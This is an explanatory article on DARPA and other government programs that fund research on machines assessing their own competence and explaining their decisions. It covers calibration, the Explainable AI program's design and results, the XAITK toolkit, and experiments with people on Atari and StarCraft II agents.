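# Government research programs on machines that know the limits of their own competence

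## What it means for a machine to know its limits, and how governments fund the research

Machine self-assessment is the branch of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies systems that estimate which tasks they can do, under what conditions they will fail, and how a task under way is likely to end. It overlaps with explainable AI, the study of how to give people useful reasons for a machine's decisions. Governments have funded research programs in both fields since 2017. The main funders have been American defense agencies, above all the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

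Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry medical supplies to an outpost over ground it has never crossed. Its operator needs to know whether the robot can do this, whether the trip is going well once it has started, and, when the robot signals that it has finished, whether it delivered the supplies intact and to the right door. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar example, in which a driverless truck carries doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The dispatcher can use an assessment before departure to release or hold the truck, during the run when news arrives of a closed road, and afterwards to decide whether the hardware or software needs an upgrade.

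A machine's competence is how well it can do a given task under given conditions, judged by a stated standard. A claim of competence that leaves out any of these is hard to check. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a truck that can avoid a gang over 80 kilometers, carrying 200 kilograms of doughnuts at no more than 50 kilometers an hour, while the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. The standard matters as much as the conditions, since a truck that always arrives on time may still crush too many doughnuts. Self-assessment is a system's own estimate of its competence, made before, during or after a task.

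Israelsen and colleagues doubt that a checklist of everything the designers assumed about roads, sensors and gangs can produce such an estimate on its own. Nobody can list all the assumptions in a complicated system, and checking them could take more computation than driving the truck. The operator also needs a probability, because a run can still succeed after an assumption breaks. For example, the gang's motorcycles may break down too.

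### Calibration and appropriate trust

A probability is useful only if it matches what happens. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate: of the tasks given 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent succeed. A common measure of how good such forecasts are is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For each task, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the task succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares:

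Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the stated probability for task i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose the supply robot has made twenty trips. It succeeded on nine of the ten trips across gravel and one of the ten across mud. Here is how four possible estimators (software that outputs a probability of success before each trip) would have scored.

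| Estimator | Output on gravel | Output in mud | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Hedged | 70% | 30% | No | 0.13 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 90% | No | 0.41 |

For the sharp estimator, the eighteen trips that went the likely way add 0.01 each and the two surprises add 0.81 each, for a total of 1.8. Dividing by twenty gives 0.09. The flat estimator is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives the operator no reason to treat mud differently from gravel. The hedged estimator is miscalibrated but still scores better than the flat one because it distinguishes between them. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell good prospects from bad ones, so a single score does not show which of these a system lacks.

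The estimators lead the operator to different decisions. Suppose a lost robot costs four times what a delivery is worth, so that sending the robot is profitable only when the chance of success is above 80 percent. With the sharp estimator, the operator sends it over gravel and keeps it out of the mud. This results in nine deliveries and one lost robot, a net gain worth five deliveries. The hedged estimator never goes above 70 percent, so the operator sends nothing, as with the flat one, and misses the profitable gravel trips. An operator who believes the overconfident estimator loses ten robots.

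Appropriate trust means that a person relies on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. A good estimator makes this possible, but the operator may misread or ignore the estimate, so several of the programs ran experiments with people.

Stated confidence also needs evidence behind it. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced the agency's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program. In it, the program manager, Jiangying Zhou, described a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. If the second figure came from about a hundred independent trials with one error, that car's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere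 from about 94.5 percent to nearly 100, which is still better than the first car's. The short record is also worrying because a hundred trips may not have included an unlit street. Calibration measured on past trips applies only to similar trips, and the supply robot's operator was asking about ground the robot had never crossed.

### Explaining a decision and predicting success

An explanation is information for the user about why a system decided or acted as it did. Explaining a decision and predicting its success are separate tasks, and a system can do either without the other. The supply robot might display a map that marks a pond as impassable and shows the chosen route bending left around it. The map can accurately explain the decision, but the operator still cannot tell from it whether the wheels will sink into the bank. A module might also correctly estimate a 90 percent chance of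 success using only a tally of past trips over similar gravel, without explaining why the robot turned left.

Israelsen and colleagues observe that methods for explaining a machine's decisions usually rest on the assumption that the machine can do the job, and don't address whether anyone should have given it the job. Explanations may still help indirectly. For example, an operator who learns that a robot classifies every flat brown surface as firm ground can predict that it will have trouble with mud. But then the operator is making the prediction, and experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve people's predictions.

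### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

Many of the systems in these programs choose one action after another, and their designers often describe the problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the truck and the gang are), a set of actions (go straight, turn, stay put), a transition model giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the doughnut problem, Israelsen and colleagues subtract 100 points for each step the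 truck spends on the road and 1,000 if it is caught, and add 1,000 if it arrives. A run that arrives after four steps on the road scores 600 points before discounting. Computers can find the best policy exactly in small problems but must approximate it in large ones. Even the best policy may fail most of the time, for example if the gang holds the only bridge.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, which helps when nobody can write down the transition probabilities. The learning program tries an action, receives a reward and a new state, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely in similar states. It repeats this, often millions of times and usually in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Many programs also learn a value for each state, a forecast of the total reward from there on. The forecast is in points, not probabilities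 of success, and it applies to the simulator. If the real mud is deeper than the simulated mud, the values can be badly wrong, and nothing in the learning procedure flags the error.

### How a DARPA program runs

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The agency runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had about 100 program managers and $3.5 billion for fiscal 2021, and in fiscal 2020 about 62 percent of its research money went to industry and 18 percent to universities. A program manager typically comes from a university, a company or elsewhere in government and serves a fixed term of three to five years. In that time the manager is expected to invent a program, win the director's approval, choose the teams and move the work forward. DARPA does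 not require peer review of proposals.

DARPA opens the program to bidders through a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals that describes the research problem and lets bidders choose the method. In its guide for staff, DARPA (2023) allows these calls only when it can expect meaningfully different technical approaches, and not for buying a specific system. A call for a single program generally includes goals, metrics and thresholds. Bidders have at least 45 days to respond, and DARPA often holds a briefing for them called a proposers day. Reviewers consider scientific merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the costs are realistic.

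DARPA calls the winning companies and university teams "performers". Their work usually runs in phases, and the program manager decides who continues by comparing progress with milestones fixed in advance. In many programs a separate government team, often from a military laboratory, designs the tests and runs them on all the performers' systems, so that performers don't evaluate their own work. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb*, the Competency-Aware Machine Learning call laid out four years of work ending in tests on Defense Department platforms.

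DARPA funds an idea for about as long as it takes to find out whether it is feasible, then ends the program. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes the agency's research programs as finite in duration. A workshop report, the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005), adds that the agency treats a later program in the same area, even under the same manager, as a new decision that earlier spending does not affect. A program's end is therefore almost no evidence that it failed. DARPA also cuts projects early when they are going badly, but readers can tell the two apart by comparing the closing date with the one in the original plan.

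### University and civilian grants

The research offices of the Navy, Army and Air Force jointly run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which has funded basic research since 1985. A Navy grant typically lasts three years with an option for two more, according to *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiatives (MURI) Program*, from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). ONR's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025), the call for fiscal 2026, lists 22 topics from the three offices, including the evaluation and monitoring of large generative AI systems, and offers typical grants of up to $1.5 million a year. Only American universities may receive the money, though companies and military laboratories may collaborate at their own expense or with other funds. The program's scale has been fairly steady.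 The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards February 2021* (2021) lists $179 million for 25 teams, or about $7 million a team over five years.

Military program officers set a MURI's topic and supervise the research closely, as at DARPA. But a MURI team usually works on its topic largely alone, without competing against other teams on the same test, and it can spend five years on a definition or theorem that would be hard to turn into a milestone.

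Ordinary civilian grants leave still more to the researchers, who generally propose their own questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, program managers at the National Science Foundation, the main American civilian funder of computer science, differ from DARPA's in that they mostly inherit existing programs, must send proposals to panels of experts, and choose largely by the panels' rankings. Applicants for these grants therefore have to persuade other scientists, while DARPA applicants have to persuade one program manager and that manager's superiors. DARPA's process is quicker and leaves more room for both odd ideas and bad ones.

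### How often DARPA's results are taken up

Transition is the adoption of a program's results by a military service, agency, company or standards body. DARPA's budget covers research and early technology development but not the later work of turning a demonstration into equipment, so another organization has to want the result enough to pay for that work.

The most hopeful figure comes from a study that DARPA commissioned. Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, followed all 18 programs that the agency began in fiscal 1991 and found that 12 had passed products to the military, a rate of 67 percent. The rate expected from industry data on new products was 18 to 25 percent. The choice of year probably raised the result, because nine of the 18 were consortia with industry or programs whose sole purpose was to insert a technology into existing equipment, and 78 percent of those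 succeeded, against 56 percent of the rest. The study also counted adoption by a major development program as success, even if nothing reached the field. However, Richardson found that DARPA keeps poor records and that its part in a product is often no longer visible once a contractor has sold it on, so other counts may be too low.

Fourteen years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. The auditors declined to give a transition rate in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) because DARPA defined and tracked transition too inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) highlights one program that DARPA labeled "follow-on development" and the auditors labeled "nontransition" because its funding had been cut off. For comparison, GAO had earlier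 found an average transition rate of over 70 percent among Defense Department programs that exist specifically to move technology into use, based on those programs' own counts.

GAO examined ten randomly chosen DARPA programs and identified four factors that helped technology transition: military or commercial demand, a link to an area of lasting interest to DARPA, active work with the future user, and clearly defined technical goals that the program met. GAO recommended that DARPA review its transition plans regularly. The Defense Department disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

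Maturity probably matters as well. Of the 12 successes from 1991, 11 had at least been demonstrated as prototypes in a realistic setting by the time they left DARPA, although Richardson had no comparable data for the failures. Much of the research on machine self-assessment has stopped earlier, at agents in simulators and small robots in laboratories.

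## DARPA's Explainable AI program: what it asked for and how the plan changed

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from May 2017 to 2021 and paid eleven teams to build machine-learning systems that give people useful reasons for their outputs. DARPA began planning the program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers. Early AI systems had worked by logical inference on symbols, so a programmer could print out the steps as a rough explanation. By 2015 neural networks were far more capable, but they produced their outputs through arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, and printing those numbers would not explain an output to anyone.

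DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016. DARPA wanted explanations for end users, not programmers. Examples included an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and a test operator deciding how to use a new autonomous vehicle on future missions.

David Gunning, the program manager, briefed bidders the next day. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions that users have for an AI system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about the reasons for a decision. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about the system's competence. The remaining question was how to correct an error. DARPA thought this was beyond most machine learning at the time, and the slides listed it as "extra credit".

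DARPA hoped that explanations would help with all six. Users would learn a system's strengths and weaknesses from its explanations, then judge for themselves when it was likely to fail. Unlike the estimators for the supply robot, the systems did not have to output a probability of success. DARPA's later Competency-Aware Machine Learning program sought machines that would make that judgment themselves.

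### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA suggested three technical strategies and let bidders combine them or propose something else.

One approach was to learn interpretable models, which a person can read directly. An example in the call is the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a program learns from data, each with a probability attached. For the supply robot, the list might be: if the ground is mud, the chance of arrival is 10 percent; otherwise, if the slope is steeper than 20 degrees, 60 percent; otherwise, 95 percent. A user who asks "When do you fail?" can read the answer from the list. However, the rules need inputs such as "mud" and "slope", and a camera supplies only pixels. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a richer kind of interpretable model, based on probability and logic, to recognize activities in videos of cooking and laboratory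 work. Users could inspect and correct the model.

Deep explanation modifies a neural network, or adds to it, so that it also produces explanations. A program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), gives the example of a system that labels a photograph as a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Researchers can train a second network to write such sentences, much as other networks write captions. DARPA noted that the second network might do this without identifying the features that the first one used. The sentence could then describe the bird accurately even if the classifier had relied on something else, such as the tree trunk.

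Model induction treats the system as a black box and fits a simpler model to its behavior. The call cites a method by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, known as LIME. To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "truck", LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random sets of them, and records the classifier's score for each altered picture. It then fits a linear model to the results:

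score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fit gives more importance to pictures closer to the original. A large weight on the wheels is reassuring, but if the road has a large weight, the classifier may report trucks on empty roads. The weights describe its behavior around one photograph, though, and may not hold for a truck in snow. To learn when the system fails, a user would need many such explanations or a model of its behavior as a whole. Charles River Analytics tried the second approach with CAMEL, which fits a causal model to a learned system.

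### Teams, phases and money

The eleven development teams came from universities and companies, and each had to build a learning system and an interface to explain it. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that five teams worked only on data analytics, where a system picks out items of interest from images, video and text. Three worked only on autonomy, where an agent learns to carry out missions in a simulator, and three worked on both.

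Some of the autonomy projects came close to studying competence. A team led by the research company PARC set out to explain what a machine-learned drone pilot could do in a flight simulator. A team at Oregon State University designed explanations for acceptance testing, in which a tester decides whether a system is fit for use.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

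DARPA planned an 18-month phase in which each team would demonstrate its system on a test problem of its choice, then a 30-month phase comparing the systems on common problems. By November 2017, the candidates for the common problems included answering questions about images, playing the strategy game StarCraft II and driving a simulated car. The evaluator would measure each system's accuracy and how much its explanations helped people.

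Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments with people. Some participants would use a conventional system, and others would use the explainable system with no explanations, partial explanations, or full explanations. If performance is better with full explanations than with none, the explanations caused the improvement. If the explainable system without explanations does worse than the conventional system, making the system explainable may have reduced accuracy.

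Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years, not counting the psychology team and the evaluator. Actual spending may have differed from these planning figures.

The program kept to its four-year schedule. Matt Turek took over from Gunning as program manager in 2019 and ran it until it ended in 2021.

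### What DARPA dropped

The largest change was to the comparisons on common problems. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described the second phase as evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator would select. The teams ended up working in a variety of domains. In 2021, the program's managers and evaluator explained that it had quickly become clear that trying many approaches across many kinds of problems would be more valuable.

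Evaluating the teams without shared problems was reasonable in a young field. A method for explaining medical images can't be applied to StarCraft, and any common problem would have favored the teams whose methods suited it. But this made the teams' results hard to compare. Gunning's original plan included a chart of learning performance against explanation effectiveness, on which the evaluator could have placed every team's system. Without shared problems, such a chart would mostly compare the difficulty of the tasks, so the program could not establish which of the three routes worked best.

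DARPA also dropped the computational model of explanation. The call required the psychology team to deliver a model after 24 months that could predict how effective an explanation would be, check its predictions each year against the development teams' results, and hand over the finished software at the end of the program. Designers could have used it to discard poor explanations without recruiting people to try them. The managers later wrote that developing the model proved "a bridge too far".

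The psychology team produced descriptive models instead. In the model that Gunning and Aha present, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the system works and when it will fail. A better mental model can improve the user's performance, and both affect whether the user trusts the system appropriately. Experimenters can measure every stage by checking whether the explanation meets quality criteria and whether the user is satisfied with it, understands the system, and does the task better. They can use the model to decide what to measure, but not to predict results, such as whether a heat map or a sentence would be more useful to a tired analyst.

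Part of the difficulty was probably that explanations have to suit their audience. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* distinguishes developers who want fine details to help modify a system, end users who need help with a decision, and regulators who want to know whether the system's decisions comply with policy. A predictive model would need to represent these people and their tasks as well as the explanation.

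The psychology team also made more practical tools. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) offers a way to compare the kinds of support that explainable systems give their users.

### Grading the experiments

The teams were testing different systems on different tasks, so the evaluator needed another way to hold them to a common standard. In the final year, Eric Vorm's team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed the explanation scoring system, which, despite its name, graded the designs of the teams' experiments with people. It covered the task and its domain, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of data.

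A team might show heat maps to students, who rate them as clear, and conclude that the maps will help drone operators decide when to take over. The students are the wrong users, and their ratings don't measure whether anyone can anticipate a failure. A sound grading system should mark this study down however high the ratings are, and should give a well-designed study a high grade even if it finds that the explanations are useless.

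The scoring system could make the teams' results more credible but not comparable, because a good study of bird identification and a good study of drone flight do not show which explanation method is better. The wider field has not solved this problem either. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that researchers at a 2025 seminar were still working on experiment designs that others could reuse.

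### Does an explainable system have to be less accurate?

In the call, DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep networks were often the most accurate systems but the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning illustrated this in his slides with a chart of about a dozen methods, but labeled the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the positions on it were judged rather than measured.

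The managers had softened this view by 2021. They reported evidence that explainability can improve performance, perhaps because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra feedback that helps it learn better representations of the world. They cautioned that this may not hold in every case.

Turek's main example of such an improvement is Guided Zoom, which came from the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (*Guided Zoom*, 2018) designed it to distinguish classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. An ordinary network's first guess was right for 86.9 percent of test photographs, but its top five guesses included the right breed for 98.9 percent. A method that chose better among those guesses could therefore correct many mistakes.

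To build one, the researchers took each training photograph that the ordinary network classified correctly and found the patch that counted most toward the right answer. They found it by passing a signal backward from the network's output for that class to the image. Then they covered that patch with a black square and, if the network still classified the photograph correctly, looked for the next most important patch. For a bird, this might produce the head, then the tail, then the right wing. They then trained a second network on all these patches to name the class from a patch alone.

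Given a new photograph, the first network proposes its top three or five classes. The software finds the patch that best supports each class, and the second network estimates the probability that the patch belongs to that class. After two further rounds of covering and searching, the software adds up a score for each class c:

score(c) = 0.4p(c) + 0.3e₀(c) + 0.2e₁(c) + 0.1e₂(c)

Here p(c) is the first network's probability for the class, and e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the second network's probabilities for the three patches. The system chooses the class with the highest score.

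In one example from Bargal and colleagues, the first network mistook a yellow-breasted chat for a yellow-throated vireo. Suppose it gave the vireo a probability of 0.5 and the chat 0.4. If the second network gave the vireo's patches 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chat's patches 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the vireo would score 0.37 and the chat 0.54, so Guided Zoom would correctly choose the chat.

Turek gives these results:

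| Photographs | Classes | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 120 | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

Bargal and colleagues' own figures for dogs and aircraft are slightly higher, at 88.4 and 89.1 percent. The gains are modest. On aircraft, Guided Zoom correctly classified about 40 more of the roughly 3,000 photographs.

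Still, the explanation method seems to have helped. In a later chapter on their group's work, Bargal and Zunino report that using random patches worked about as well as using the original images alone, so the gain depended on choosing the right patches. But there are other ways to find them. A competing network designed to attend to several parts of an object scored 86.5 percent on birds without Guided Zoom, which was higher than the ordinary network's score with it. Adding Guided Zoom raised the competing network's score to 87.7 percent.

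Guided Zoom checks whether the classifier relies on the kinds of image patches that led to right answers in training, though Turek's slides present it as a check that the classifier is looking in the correct places. If most training photographs of one aircraft showed the same airline's colors, patches of those colors would count as good evidence, and Guided Zoom might misidentify another aircraft in the same colors with more confidence than the classifier alone.

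The accuracy figures also do not measure whether people understood the classifier better, since they were calculated without users. Both networks remained as hard to interpret as before. Guided Zoom still gets 15 percent of the birds wrong, and it does not indicate which of its answers an analyst should doubt. Its scores might help with this, but someone would first have to check their calibration.

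Bargal and Zunino describe another experiment that bears more directly on the supposed trade-off because it changed the classifier itself. During training, they periodically made the network rely on the part of the image that contained the object, such as a skateboard. Afterwards, the network did better on kinds of images absent from its training, including sketches and paintings. The number of images that it both classified correctly and explained well also rose by 25 percent, with no loss of accuracy. An explanation counted as good if the most important point on the network's heat map fell on the object. This standard is narrow, because a user can know that the network relies on the right part of an image and still not know when it will misclassify the object.

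These results show that the tension between accuracy and explainability does not always hold. An explanation method can improve a deep network, and a network can become somewhat easier to explain without losing accuracy. But the original worry was mainly about choosing between kinds of model, such as a readable rule list and a deep network. Guided Zoom provides little evidence about that choice, and DARPA dropped the common tests that might have measured the difference.

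### The XAITK toolkit

DARPA required the teams to deliver software as well as papers. After the main program, DARPA funded a one-year follow-on in which Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley-led team, built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). The toolkit's public website collects code, papers and reports from the program.

The part under active development is xaitk-saliency, a free software package that Hu, Tunison and colleagues introduced in *Xaitk-Saliency*. It produces saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an input mattered most to a system's output. According to the XAITK documentation, the package favors black-box methods because people who test a model may not have access to its internals.

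RISE, from Bargal and Zunino's group, is one such method. It covers an image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and records the model's score for each masked image. It then adds the masks together, weighting each by its score, to produce a heat map. If the score for "aircraft" stays high whenever the tail is visible, the map highlights the tail. Unlike LIME, RISE does not fit a linear model. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because every mask requires another run of the model.

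The Defense Department has taken up this part of the program's work through its Chief Digital and AI Office, whose Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops software for testing AI models across the department. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* lists XAITK as one of the company's contributions. Kitware (2024) announced another $2.2 million in November 2024 to continue work on XAITK and on a companion toolkit that tests how well vision models perform under changed conditions. An earlier contract was worth $1.7 million. An extension now connects XAITK to JATIC's other tools, so testers can run it on the same models and datasets.

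This counts as a narrow transition. The department adopted a set of tools for producing heat maps, but the contracts don't show how often testers use them or whether a heat map has ever led anyone to reject a model.

As of 2026, Kitware still maintains the toolkit, which covers image classification, image comparison, object detection and reinforcement learning. Kitware is developing a separate toolkit, MAGNET, for language models and other generative AI, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*.

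## What the Explainable AI program's experiments with people found

About 12,700 people took part in the Explainable AI program's experiments, according to Turek. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the tasks, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the tasks on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

Participants generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but it was harder to show that explanations helped them perform better. Turek concludes that explanations help only when the task is hard enough for people to need them, and that they are more useful when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of reading them can also make people perform worse. If the supply robot's route is obviously fine, an operator who studies a map of its reasoning loses time and makes the same decision anyway.

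### Measuring understanding and trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed ways to measure each stage of the psychology team's model. Independent judges first use a checklist to grade the explanation for qualities such as clarity and precision. Users then rate how satisfied they are with it. In a trial of the satisfaction scale, eight volunteers gave experts' explanations of things like cruise control an average of 43 points and deliberately bad ones an average of 30, but the difference was not statistically significant.

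Satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding because people overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. A better test is to show users a new case and ask what the AI will do, how sure they are, and why. Researchers can also ask users to write down how the system works, then split each answer into single statements and count how many match an expert's account. If the expert's account of cruise control contains six statements and a user's account includes three of them, the user's account is 50 percent complete. Hoffman and colleagues recommend combining several methods. In earlier research on industrial control, people ran a simulated process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

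Trust is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an operator must approve or refuse 20 robot trips, and 10 of them would succeed. Without explanations, the operator approves six of the good trips and four of the bad ones. With explanations, the operator approves nine good trips and seven bad ones. The operator relies on the robot much more with explanations, and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire, but makes 12 correct decisions either way.

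### The game player that had memorized its moves

Charles River Analytics worked with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. They started with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, scores points the first time each segment is covered, and must avoid five enemies. Their agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the screen, predicts the total future reward for each possible move, and makes the move with the highest prediction. The agent regularly finished most or all of the first level. It sometimes headed toward an enemy and turned onto another line at the last moment.

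The researchers wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on". To produce them, they changed one thing in the game at a time and checked whether the agent's move changed. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, recall that the agent did not react consistently to these changes. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent, not their explanation software.

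In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), filling in a single segment before the game began cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though this left less of the board to cover. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered any segment. The altered boards were not much harder, since agents trained on them earned 77 percent of the normal reward with filled segments and 90 percent with new starting positions.

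The agent also did worse when the researchers removed enemies, which ought to make the game easier. This result is less clear, because even an agent trained with enemies missing earned only 14 percent of the normal reward.

Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had not learned a general rule for others. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because it's in the script but has no idea what the character would do in an unscripted scene.

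The agent's forecasts did not help in spotting this. Witty and colleagues found that on the normal board the forecasts were off by only a little, and were too low about as often as too high, but in unfamiliar situations they were always too high. An operator who treated them as self-assessments would have been misled most just when the agent was about to fail. However, there was a warning sign in the network's last layer, where the activity in the situations the agent handled worst was unlike anything from training. A separate program could measure that difference.

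Other learning algorithms shared this weakness to varying degrees. The team compared them in CoinRun, a game designed for training agents in many related environments. After training on 10,000 variants, an algorithm called PPO2, which adjusts its policy directly instead of forecasting rewards, succeeded in about 90 percent of new variants. The deep Q-network succeeded in about 80 percent. In a simpler task, balancing a pole for 500 steps from much more varied starting positions than in training, PPO2 succeeded 92 percent of the time and the deep Q-network 82 percent. MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans ahead, did best for up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the team had let it plan. Over 500 steps, it did better than the deep Q-network but worse than PPO2.

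More varied training also helped in Amidar. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward on altered boards as the original agent. Training for longer on the same board slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with changes.

The Amidar agent shows a limit that better explanation software can't remove. If a policy contains no general rule about enemies, then the explanation "it turned to avoid the enemy" is made up, however convincing it sounds. The statement "its score collapses when a segment is already filled" can still be true, and anyone with the simulator can check it. This kind of statement describes the agent's behavior, not what it understands, but people can only discover it if they try the right change to the game.

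### Reporting where the agent fails

Charles River then built an interface that gave such reports. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a graph with two measures. One was the gap between the reward that the agent forecast and the reward it went on to receive. The other was the distance from the current situation s to the nearest one in training:

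distance(s) = min ‖F(s′) − F(s)‖², over all stored training situations s′

Here F is the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. A large distance means the network represents the situation as unlike anything it trained on. A panel of "what if" tests showed how the agent would do if someone added a segment, filled one in or moved the player. The border was green if the agent would still earn more than 75 percent of its average reward in unaltered games, and red otherwise. Computing the forecast error required playing the game to the end, so the interface was suitable for reviewing an agent but not for giving warnings during a game.

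Eighteen people took part in the evaluation. One group used this interface and the other saw only the game. Both groups watched three agents play, answered questionnaires on a five-point scale, and then used 36 still frames to predict how well each agent would do.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 | 0.058 |
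| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 | 0.03 |

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the trust result missed the usual 0.05 threshold. It also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12. The acceptance questions asked whether the interface would be a useful aid for understanding the agents, so it is unsurprising that the version with more information scored higher. One of the trust items was "I am confident in the Automated Game Player," and a lower score on it might have been better because the agent was so brittle.

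Predictions were only slightly more accurate with explanations. The participants liked the failure reports, but there is little sign that they learned when the agents would fail. An experiment with 18 people could easily miss a moderate effect, though.

### Working around an AI's flaws in StarCraft II

Charles River's final experiment produced a clearer benefit. The team built a small StarCraft II scenario in which ten marines in two groups defend a base against waves of alien "roaches". A participant could control both groups or hand one to an AI. An earlier scenario had failed because it needed an AI too sophisticated to explain in the hour or so each participant would spend on the explanations.

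The researchers deliberately gave the AIs flaws that made them perform badly in about a third of the waves. One AI stopped shooting and walked toward the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants therefore had a good reason to learn when to use the AI.

Participants got help from CAMEL, a causal explanation system. Its inputs were things a player could name, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map or the marines' health, and its outputs were predictions of the AI's actions. CAMEL could identify what had led to a choice by changing an input and checking whether the predicted action changed.

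Usually many changes would alter the action, and the software had to decide which to show. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody waters them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people mention only the gardener. The team found no general way to automate that judgment.

Each participant played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying CAMEL's explanations. The explanations improved participants' understanding of the AI and their joint performance with it. Participants became better at choosing when to use the AI. They also moved their own marines to lure enemies out of the area that triggered a failure, so they could keep using it. Practice may have contributed, because the explanations came last, but the team found no significant improvement without them.

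The StarCraft result depends on the AIs having flaws simple enough to state in a sentence. The researchers had built a simple rule into each AI, so there was a real rule for CAMEL to find. The Amidar agent had acquired its flaws in training, and no such rule described its choices. The StarCraft experiment is good evidence that people can use an accurate account of an AI's failures, but weaker evidence that software can produce such accounts when the failures occur naturally.

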